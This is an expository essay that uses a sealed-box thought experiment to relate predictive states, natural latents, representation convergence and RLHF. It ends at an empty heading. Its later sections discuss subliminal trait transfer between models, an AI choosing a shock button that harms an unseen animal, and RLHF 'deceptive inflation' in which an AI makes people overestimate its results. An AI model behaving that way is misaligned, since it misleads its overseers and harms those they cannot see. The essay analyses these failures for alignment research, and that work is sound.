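Physicists have long disagreed about whether this kind of grouping is a property of the world or of the observer. A microstate of a gas gives the position and velocity of every particle. A macrostate gives only a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and temperature, so many microstates share each macrostate. Shalizi and Moore ask why physicists should prefer one set of bulk quantities to another.

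Predictive states are built from whatever an observer can measure and wants to predict, which is a subjective choice. The observer then checks whether the present measurements predict future ones as well as the whole history does. A particle's position fails this test, because its next position also depends on its velocity. The magnetic field applied to a piece of iron also fails, because the iron's response depends on the fields it has been in before. The observer can forecast that response equally well by keeping the history of fields or by also measuring the iron's magnetisation. For both the particle and the iron, the predictive states are finer than the original measurements.

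Predictive states can also be coarser than the observer's measurements. In some liquid crystals, reversing a rod-shaped molecule end to end makes no physical difference. An observer who recorded which way the molecules pointed would be recording random variation, and could merge opposite directions without losing any predictive power. Shalizi and Moore also imagine measuring the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. By the next measurement the gas has mixed so thoroughly that the old readings are useless for prediction, so all histories belong to one predictive state.

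The same thing could happen to an observer with a probe in the sealed box. Suppose the animal's pain came and went at random, independently from one minute to the next. The probe would show the pain perfectly, but one minute's reading would not help to predict the next. The observer's predictive states would therefore merge histories that end in pain with histories that end in comfort. A quotient of hidden states would keep pain and comfort separate, because the current reading is among the things it is used to predict. An agent that remembers only its predictive state can thus lose a distinction that its sensors have just detected.

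Shalizi and Moore argue that once an observer has chosen what to measure and predict, the dynamics fully determine which histories share a forecast, and therefore what the predictive states are. Their main example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure. Its internal energy is the only bulk quantity that can still vary, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits, whereas specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits.

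| Description | Bits to specify the state | Time step | Bits that bear on the future | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 33.3 | 1 millisecond | 28.9 | 0.87 |
| Microstate | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 nanosecond | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 |

The last column shows what they call predictive efficiency. The coarse description is more efficient even though its time step is a million times longer. They say that a coarse description emerges from a finer one when its predictive efficiency is higher.

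The higher score is no reason to think the coarse description is more real or more important. Shalizi and Moore write that descriptions at different levels coexist because they answer different questions, and conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions". In the sealed box, the question of what the lamp will do has a definite answer using two states, and the question of what the lamp and probe will do has a definite answer using four. The dynamics determine both answers but give no reason to ask about the animal.

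### Two kinds of argon

Shalizi and Moore offer their view as an alternative to that of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that entropy depends on what an observer knows. They object that on such a view "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". Jaynes's best-known example does not have that consequence, and it shows that his view is closer to theirs than the objection suggests.

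Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that only A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an undiscovered element. A partition separates one mole of A1 from one mole of A2 at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition lets the gases mix. For an observer who has never heard of Whifnium, the entropy change is zero, because every quantity this observer can measure stays the same, and putting the partition back restores the original state as far as they can measure.

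For an observer who can tell the two kinds apart, the entropy has risen by

ΔS = nR ln 2 = 2 × 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 11.5 J/K

where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. This observer can also use the difference. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through but not A1, so A1 pushes against it as it expands into the whole container. At 300 kelvin this yields about 1.7 kilojoules of work. A second piston, made of an element that lets through only A1, yields the same amount from A2. The total of about 3.5 kilojoules equals the temperature times the entropy change.

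If the gases simply mix, every atom may follow the same path whichever observer is watching. An observer's ignorance does not cause gases to mix or ice to melt. The observers assign different entropies to the same microstate, and Jaynes says neither is wrong, because they have in mind different sets of possible measurements and manipulations. He compares this to fishing, where the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact but depends on what the person knows about fish.

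Jaynes also limits the observer, who may choose any set of variables that have reproducible relations with one another, such as an equation of state. This is similar to Shalizi and Moore's requirement that good variables predict their own future. The main difference is that Jaynes accepts any set that works for the measurements at hand, while Shalizi and Moore have a procedure for adding or dropping distinctions after the initial choice until they reach a unique set.

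After Whifnium is discovered, an experimenter can still ignore it in any experiment that does not involve it, because the old thermodynamics remains correct there. But when the informed observer uses the pistons in front of the ignorant one, the ignorant observer sees heat turn entirely into work while the argon ends up apparently unchanged, which looks like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The people's model of the lamp fails in the same way when an AI begins to control the lamp. Jaynes adds that a third observer, who knows that A2 is a mixture of two kinds, could show the second observer a similar apparent violation, and so on without end.

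A later paper with the same title, *The Gibbs Paradox* (2018), raises the worry that leaving the matter to the experimenter plays down any objective meaning of entropy. This worry has some force if entropy is supposed to be a property of the gas alone. But the gas and the available pistons together objectively determine the amount of work, just as the world and the observer's sensors and actions together determine a predictive quotient.

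In quantum mechanics, an observer can sometimes extract work from a difference it cannot measure. Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, consider two gases that differ only in the spin of their particles, and an observer who can measure and manipulate the particles' positions but not their spins. If the gases were classical, this observer could get no more work from mixing them than from mixing one gas with itself. In the quantum case it can get more, and for very many particles in a large enough space it can get as much as an observer who also has access to the spins. This is possible because the joint quantum state of identical particles must have a particular symmetry, which ties the symmetry of the spins to that of the positions, so the spins affect what the observer can measure. *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated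 quantum systems* (2025) also treats the paradox as a matter of observers' differing abilities, using an observer who can tell an atom's ground state from two excited states but cannot tell those two apart.

### When better sensors give fewer predictive states

Better sensors never make an observer's classes of hidden states coarser, but the same is not always true of predictive states. A small example shows that an AI with better sensors than people may be unable to recover people's predictive states by merging some of its own.

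Suppose the world has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step. An AI sees the state exactly. People get a reading of "0" or "1" that is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. The AI's forecasts depend only on the current state, so it needs two predictive states.

People start with no idea which state the world is in. After seeing one "1", they think state 1 is 80 percent likely. The chance that the world will be in state 1 at the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the chance of another "1" is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. If they see a second "1", their confidence in state 1 rises to 0.92 and the chance of a third "1" rises to 0.701. After three, the chance of a fourth is 0.717. As the run continues, this chance approaches 0.723 but never reaches it. Other sequences give other values between 0.277 and 0.723, and no finite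 number of predictive states can cover them all.

Now suppose the world has been in state 1 for the first two steps. The AI knows this, but people may have had any of four pairs of readings.

| People's readings, in order | Probability of these readings | People's forecast of "1" next | AI's forecast of "1" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.701 | 0.74 |
| 0, 1 | 0.16 | 0.540 | 0.74 |
| 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.460 | 0.74 |
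| 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.299 | 0.74 |

The AI predicts the next reading better than people can, and its forecast is the same in all four rows. The people are in a different predictive state in each row, but the AI's predictive state does not show which one. Giving the AI pooled sensors, so that it sees both the world's state and the people's readings, does not change this. It still needs only two predictive states, because once it knows the current state, earlier readings do not improve its predictions.

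Shalizi and Moore appear to rule this out. They argue that if one set of measurements is a coarser version of another, and the finer set already predicts its own future, the causal states of the coarser set "cannot be any finer" than those of the finer one. They assume noiseless measurements, and the people's readings are noisy, but the conflict remains even if the errors are made part of the world, so that the AI sees both the state and whether the current reading is wrong. If an error follows an error 28 percent of the time and follows a correct reading 18 percent of the time, the overall error rate stays at 20 percent, and each of the four combinations the AI might see gives a different forecast. The people's reading is then an exact function of what the AI sees, and all of Shalizi and Moore's conditions hold. Yet the people's forecast of another "1" is 0.714 after the readings 1, 1 and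 0.579 after 0, 1, and the AI's current state does not determine which pair they had.

The remark does hold if the dynamics are deterministic and reversible, as they are for a gas in classical mechanics. The exact microstate then determines the whole past and future. An observer who knew it could calculate every coarse reading anyone had ever taken, and so work out anyone's predictive state. Shalizi and Moore also allow random dynamics, under which the world can reach the same state by different routes. The remark also holds for complete records. If an AI keeps every reading people have taken, their predictive state is a function of that record. The AI loses that state only when it compresses the record to the minimum needed for its own forecasts.

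To recover people's predictive state, the AI has to model what they have seen. If it has access to their readings, it can repeat their calculation, updating a second number alongside the state of the world. Otherwise it can only assign probabilities, like those in the table. A minimal predictor needs to model what people have seen only if their beliefs affect something it observes. For example, if people ring a bell whenever their forecast of "1" is above 0.7, an AI that has to predict the bell must take into account which readings they have had.

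So better sensors can also cause a model to erase distinctions. The people might reasonably want not to be confidently wrong about the world. That goal depends on both the state and their own forecast, and an AI that keeps only its two predictive states has nothing that represents their forecast. The same gap matters to anyone who wants to read out an AI's knowledge in terms people would recognise.

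### What trained networks keep and merge

Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, describe a cognitive agent as one that builds a minimal optimal predictor of its environment. This is their modelling assumption, and experiments are needed to determine whether a neural network trained to predict ends up with the states of such a predictor.

The earliest direct test was on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol, or token, in sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. For each sequence they calculated the belief state, which is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would give to the hidden states. They could recover the belief states with a linear map from the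 residual stream, the vector of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The recovered states included a fractal pattern that theory predicted for one of the processes. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence.

Another of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. To an observer who has just seen the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer must remember the first to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. But the researchers could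 find all the distinctions only by combining the activity of every layer. The final layer, which is used only to predict the next token, had lost many of these distinctions.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers an explanation of how attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a sequence, builds these patterns. Both papers study small networks trained on the test processes themselves.

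Large language models show similar structure without such training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear maps fitted to 1,000 later positions and tested on 4,000 others recovered the correct belief states from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. The researchers also replaced the part of the activity that carried the belief. Predictions stayed about as good when the new belief was correct but became much worse when it was unrelated. This is good evidence that the models use the beliefs, although the researchers had chosen processes that the models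 could predict well. The smallest model gave weaker results.

Networks can also favour a simpler structure over a more accurate one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. Representing every joint belief would take 242 dimensions, but keeping a separate belief about each process takes only 10. The networks used about 10. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best predictions. The networks still learned them first and only gradually added dimensions for the dependence, so early in training they discarded information that would have improved their predictions.

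In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which situations a network treats as alike when it learns something new, rather than looking for states inside it. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. They then made 100 sets of 100 positions and gave every distinct board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained a copy of the network on each set and checked its predictions for other positions. If a network represents games by their boards, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should not consistently give the same label to different boards.

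The networks had learned to play legally, and the transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. But it scored only 0.624 for separating different boards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.843. The researchers suspected that training had taught the networks to group boards by their legal next moves, so they scored pairs of different boards with the same legal moves separately from pairs whose legal moves differed.

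| Network | Separation score, same legal moves | Separation score, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five networks were more likely to confuse two boards when both had the same legal moves. Two such boards can lead to different legal moves later in the game, so an ideal predictor would distinguish them. The networks therefore tended towards a coarser grouping than the predictive quotient.

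The models retained some of the finer distinctions. With 500 examples in each set instead of 100, the transformer's separation score rose to 0.853, although it also became less consistent about identical boards. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to say which player had more discs, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer with no previous training on the game. These results are compatible with the belief states that other researchers found inside networks. A linear map can recover a distinction present in a network's activity, while the labelling test shows whether the network relies on that distinction when it has few examples to learn from. If people taught an AI a value from a few examples, it could therefore apply that value according to the coarser grouping, even if its internal activity contained the distinction they cared about.

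In their other main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted the positions of simulated planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, its answers implied a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. However, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, even though the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. Mass is therefore close to being an erased distinction, and a model could predict positions almost perfectly without representing it. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying two force values for each test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which do affect each other's paths, and the network still failed to recover Newton's law.

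None of these experiments tests whether a network tracks what another observer has seen. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes closest. It trained networks to predict the combined output of two agents that respond to each other. If the agents start out independent, the ideal belief about the pair always splits into a belief about each one's internal state, and the networks represented the two beliefs separately. An agent's internal state carries whatever it retains from its past inputs, so this is a basic form of modelling what another observer has seen. It arose in networks that had to predict both agents' behaviour. The people in the two-state example only take readings, so an AI trained on the state of the world alone would gain nothing by tracking them.

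## Natural latents and the claim that good concepts do not depend on the observer

An AI that models only the state of the world doesn't need to track what people have seen of it, so its concepts may not include theirs. However, a theorem guarantees that they will for one class of concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the data with latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers rather than observes, and Alice's variables may be completely different from Bob's.

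### The translation theorem

Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could calculate hers, if these conditions hold:

- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible pair of values of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: given the value of an agent's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent explains everything they have in common. This must hold for both agents.
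- Redundancy: Alice's latent can take only one value given X₁ alone, and only one value given X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, each containing very many molecules. Either chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about those of the other, so temperature also mediates. If Bob is an alien physicist with no word for temperature, but his model explains everything the chunks have in common, it must contain the temperature in some form.

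The proof is short. Let R be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. By redundancy, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given B as well. But both of these are R, so R is independent of itself:

P(R = r | B) = P(R = r | B) × P(R = r | B)

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given B, every value of R is therefore either certain or impossible, so B determines R.

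This argument uses the redundancy of Alice's latent but not its mediation. Mediation rules out trivial latents such as a constant, which is redundant but explains nothing. Redundancy is necessary too. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, or he could choose X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of any latent Bob might choose, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. A causal state, by contrast, keeps whatever in the past helps predict the future, even if it could not be recovered from the future alone.

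Real data satisfy these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits and show that Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where ε is the error in mediation and δ the error in redundancy. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches almost always have the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. The theorem has no similar general error bound for disagreement about the data, which is a limitation if an AI predicts the shared data better than people do.

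### What happens when the AI has extra sensors

Alice and Bob have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell note that there may be "additional observables over which the agents disagree", which can include the readings of an AI's extra sensors.

In the sealed box, let X₁ and X₂ be two glances at the lamp, with nobody pressing the button in between. The lamp's state is a natural latent because either glance reveals it and it fully explains why the glances match. Any AI whose latent explains that match must represent whether the lamp is on, whatever the rest of its model is like. An exact map must therefore exist for this concept, whereas de Blanc had to search for a good map between two models.

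The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose the AI's latent is a pair, the lamp's state and the animal's condition. The pair still mediates between the two glances, because adding an independent variable to a mediator leaves the glances independent given the pair. The AI can calculate the lamp's state from the pair, but not the pair from the lamp's state. The same construction works for anything the AI's extra sensors reveal that is independent of the shared data, so no fact about the shared data can make such a latent a function of people's latents.

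The animal's condition can be a good natural latent for the AI. Suppose the condition lasts for hours, comfort and pain are equally likely at first, and the probe gives one reading a minute. Each reading is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the condition, which is too much for redundancy. Nine readings leave at most about 0.01 bits, because their majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times. Two batches of nine readings are also independent given the condition, so the condition is very nearly a natural latent between them.

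People have no batches of data that would do the same. Even with the flickering lamp, they would need about 19 days per batch to reduce the chance of error to 5 percent.

Which latents are natural also depends on how someone divides the data.

| Data compared | Natural latent between them |
|---|---|
| Two glances at the lamp | The lamp's state |
| Two batches of probe readings | The animal's condition |
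| Two batches of lamp and probe readings together | Both |
| The lamp readings and the probe readings | Only a constant |

In the last row, the lamp and the probe have nothing in common to explain. This matches the earlier result, where the common coarsening of an observer who sees only the lamp and one who sees only the probe merged all four states. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to divide up the data.

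The theorem also does not guarantee that the AI will represent a concept people already had. Nothing the people see reveals the animal's condition, so the condition is not natural over the data they share with the AI. The AI with the probe is likely to represent the condition, but only because its own data depend on that condition.

### The territory-first argument

Even if naturalness depends on the data, people and AIs might still arrive at the same concepts because physics leaves them few useful alternatives. Wentworth makes this argument, which he calls "territory-first", in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). His example is again a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities. If every collision multiplied an error by 100, an initial error of one part in 10²⁰ would ruin the forecast after ten collisions, which take a few billionths of a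 second in air. Only information about quantities that stay fixed, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, remains useful. Wentworth concludes that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to forecast the gas from these quantities.

He generalises this with a result he calls the Telephone Theorem: information that travels over a long time or distance must be approximately conserved. Such information is also redundant, since an observer can recover it at many points on the route. For example, every large chunk of the gas has roughly the same energy per molecule.

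This gives some protection to any fact that leaves many durable copies. If a forest burns down, the soil, satellite pictures and people's memories all record it, so AIs with very different sensors could learn about the fire and would probably find the concept useful. Local and hidden facts get much less protection. Pain affects an animal's heart rate, hormones and posture, so the sealed box contains several copies of the information, but none reaches the outside. A brief pain may leave no copies an hour later, even in the animal. An agent that kept only long-lived information would discard this information, though people may care about a moment of pain even if it has no lasting effects.

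Even for a gas, the useful quantities depend partly on the observer's instruments. A mixture of Jaynes's two kinds of argon has two conserved particle counts, and someone with Whifnium could measure their ratio in any large, well-mixed chunk. Anyone else needs only the total count. Both counts are conserved regardless of who observes the gas, but their ratio isn't useful to every observer.

A commenter on Wentworth's post accepts that natural abstractions exist but suggests that some concepts depend on how a particular mind is built. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less natural for AIs. Redundancy weakens this objection, because human humour has left traces in millions of jokes and conversations, and a system trained on any large sample might recover much of what people find funny. The commenter also argues that how people will extend their values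 as they learn and reflect depends on the architecture of their minds. This is harder to answer, since records of what people have valued so far may fit many extensions.

### Measurements of convergence between models

If the world strongly constrains which concepts are useful, separately trained models should come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that agents' concepts usually converge in practice.

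Networks can predict well without learning similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes several image classifiers trained on the same task. Two of them performed about equally well, but one placed its cluster of trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed it between cars and horses.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. They counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

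Some measures of similarity between networks increase with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance correlations can appear, and deeper networks provide more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled which caption went with which image, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling usually produced.

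Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how far two networks agree on the overall geometry of a set of items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but that there is little evidence of convergence in overall geometry.

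However, ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 percent of the collection, so a match may show only that both models group cars with cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger collections. Overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collections, two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1 percent of the collection as it grew, overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. This suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

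Researchers still dispute whether larger structures converge. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items in each model's representation into a single tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two trees shared. The number of shared links increased with the models' ability, even after correction for chance, but the trend flattened when link lengths had to match more closely. They take this as evidence that models converge on a global pattern of relationships, though much less on distances.

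Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats a local one. They also found that some of the loss of the CKA trend comes from correcting a score chosen as the best of many layer pairs. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA's relationship with language-model size kept the same direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

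Of these experiments, the comparisons of images and captions are the most like the sealed box, because a caption leaves out much of what its picture shows. To test whether this missing information explained the disagreement between language and vision models, Koepke and colleagues gave the language models longer descriptions of the pictures. Agreement with vision models improved up to about 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. It reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models on CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure, but only 51 to 58 percent on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances. The missing information therefore explains part of the gap, but the models also seem to differ in how they organise the information they do have.

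### Shared reality or shared training data

Models may also agree because they learned from similar material. People wrote the text and took the photographs, usually of things that interested them and with cameras designed around the wavelengths human eyes can see. Some critics argued in 2026 that convergence on such data shows how humans record the world but reveals little about which concepts every intelligent observer would need. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity that remains after training to "shared architecture and shared data statistics".

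One of its experiments supports the point about architecture. Language models with random weights, which have learned nothing about the world, had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. A high CKA score is therefore poor evidence that two models have found the same structure in the world. But the result depends on the measure. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared displacements between representations and found almost no similarity between untrained networks, so architecture alone does not explain the similarity it found between trained ones. The paper does not determine how much of that similarity comes from shared training data, because models of this size can't be trained on completely independent data.

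Models trained on something other than photographs and prose provide a better test. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some read molecules as strings of symbols, while others received the three-dimensional positions of the atoms. These two kinds represented small molecules more similarly than any vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' study represented images and captions. Models of materials also became more like the best model as their energy predictions improved. Human taste in photographs cannot explain these results, so the critics' explanation is at best incomplete.

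The same experiments also support the critics in part. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the similarity between models depended more on their training data than on their architecture. For structures very unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. By some measures, these representations were more alike across models than those of familiar structures, because the models all left out much the same information. Models can therefore converge by erasing the same distinctions.

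Similar structure also doesn't establish similar content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what determines the content of a representation. In the sealed box, a model of the lamp and a model of the animal's condition each have two states. If the lamp and the condition change at random at the same rate, the two models have identical structure, but one is about light and the other is about pain.

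The evidence is strongest for a limited kind of convergence, in which models with informative data about the same things tend to form similar broad groupings, even when the data come in different forms. These experiments compare how two models represent the same items, or two descriptions of the same items. None of them gives one model a sensor for something about which the other has no information. People could agree perfectly with an AI about every photograph of the sealed box and still not know whether the AI's probe had given it further concepts.

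### Traits passed through apparently meaningless data

Models can also pick up distinctions that people miss in the same data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers developed the same trait, although the numbers looked meaningless to people. The trait passed to the student when both started from the same model, but generally not when they started from different ones.

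A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to the starting weights. On any set of inputs, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

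Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly towards it whenever the two models' outputs differ. This holds even if the inputs don't mention cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so copying the same outputs may not move it towards the trait.

The calculation doesn't guarantee that a trait will become noticeable, and later work suggests that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Transmission was strongest when that set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when training adjusted all the model's weights. It also depended on whether the context during testing matched the context during training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students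 also moved towards traits related to the teacher's, especially early in training, and that the effects became more distinct later.

The numbers contain evidence of the trait. If teachers with and without it produced numbers with exactly the same probabilities, students trained on them would turn out the same on average. With enough samples, people could in principle detect the difference, as they could with the flickering lamp. People and the student receive the same digits, but the student's starting weights make it respond to a difference that people would need a statistical test to find. Describing an observer only by its sensors and actions leaves out this effect of the starting weights, which matters in practice. Two models with the same starting weights could both learn the distinction, and a measure of convergence would count it as agreement, even though the people who supplied the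 data did not know it was there.

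## Learning goals from people who see less than the AI

An AI with the probe can forecast the animal's pain, but whether its plans avoid that pain depends on its goal. Suppose the people outside the sealed box define the goal in their own two-state model, where lit is worth 1 and dark is worth 0.

### Carrying the human goal over unchanged

Each of the AI's four classes lies inside one of the people's two, so a function q sends every state in the AI's model to a state in theirs. The simplest translation gives each AI state the utility of the human state that contains it:

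V(s) = U_H(q(s))

where U_H is the people's two-state utility function. This agrees with the people's goal wherever their model applies, but it also makes the AI indifferent between any two states that look the same to people.

The indifference becomes harmful as soon as a painful option is slightly more likely to light the lamp. Suppose the ordinary button lights the lamp with probability 0.990, while the button that also shocks the animal has a better electrical contact and lights it with probability 0.991.

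| Button | Value under the carried-over goal | Value under the original utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Shock | 0.991 | −9.009 |

The AI presses the shock button, and would do so even for an advantage of one in a million, because V gives pain no weight. The probe doesn't help, since V doesn't depend on its reading. If nine out of ten available plans hurt the animal, and the harm is unrelated to how well a plan works the lamp, then the best plan for the lamp has a nine-in-ten chance of hurting the animal.

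People who remember the animal would not choose this goal on purpose, but they can end up with it if they judge the AI's work by what they see.

### How feedback depends on beliefs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts at a task, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the AI learns to score highly on that function. Standard analyses assume that people see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what the program learns when people see only part of what happened.

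Let τ be a sequence of states s₀, s₁, … that an attempt passes through. Its return is the total reward along the way,

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)

where R is the reward for each state and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. People who see everything prefer τ to τ′ with probability σ(β(G(τ) − G(τ′))). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably people pick the better attempt. Because σ is invertible, the choice frequencies reveal every difference in return, which fixes G up to an added constant.

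Now suppose people see only a sequence of observations o. The belief matrix B has a row for each o and a column for each τ, and each entry B(τ | o) is the probability people give to τ after seeing o. They value what they saw at the average

(BG)(o) = Σ_τ B(τ | o) G(τ)

and prefer o to o′ with probability

σ(β((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)))

A standard program doesn't model these beliefs and treats the choices as judgments of the attempts themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, the program gives each attempt τ the value (BG)(o), where o is what people saw of it, so attempts that look the same get the same value. Ordinary RLHF therefore produces the unchanged carry-over without anyone specifying it.

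Lang and colleagues identify two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and so looks better than that policy. In overjustification, the AI gives up real value to keep people from underestimating its results, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults is present whenever the AI learns a policy that is not truly optimal but looks better than every truly optimal policy.

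A better program would take the beliefs into account. Their Theorem 5.2 says how much it could learn, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B. A return function G̃ fits all of the people's choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c does not affect which policy is best. The matrix Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence, so its image im Γ contains every return function that a reward function could produce. The kernel ker B contains every function on sequences whose average is zero under the people's beliefs, whatever they see. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. The proof is that the people's choices determine BG up to a constant, so two return functions that fit those choices can differ, apart from a constant, only by a function that B averages to zero.

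If we consider a single moment in the sealed box, each sequence contains only one state and Γ changes nothing, so the ambiguity is the whole kernel of B. Suppose people assign probability 0.1 to the animal being in pain, whatever the lamp shows. Then the three utility functions below produce identical choices.

| State or average | True values | Ignores pain | Prefers pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit, comfortable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
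| Lit, in pain | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| Dark, comfortable | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Dark, in pain | −10 | −1 | 8 |
| Average when lit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average when dark | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The comparisons show that people prefer the lamp lit by 1. They don't even show whether people think pain is bad.

### The hidden error message

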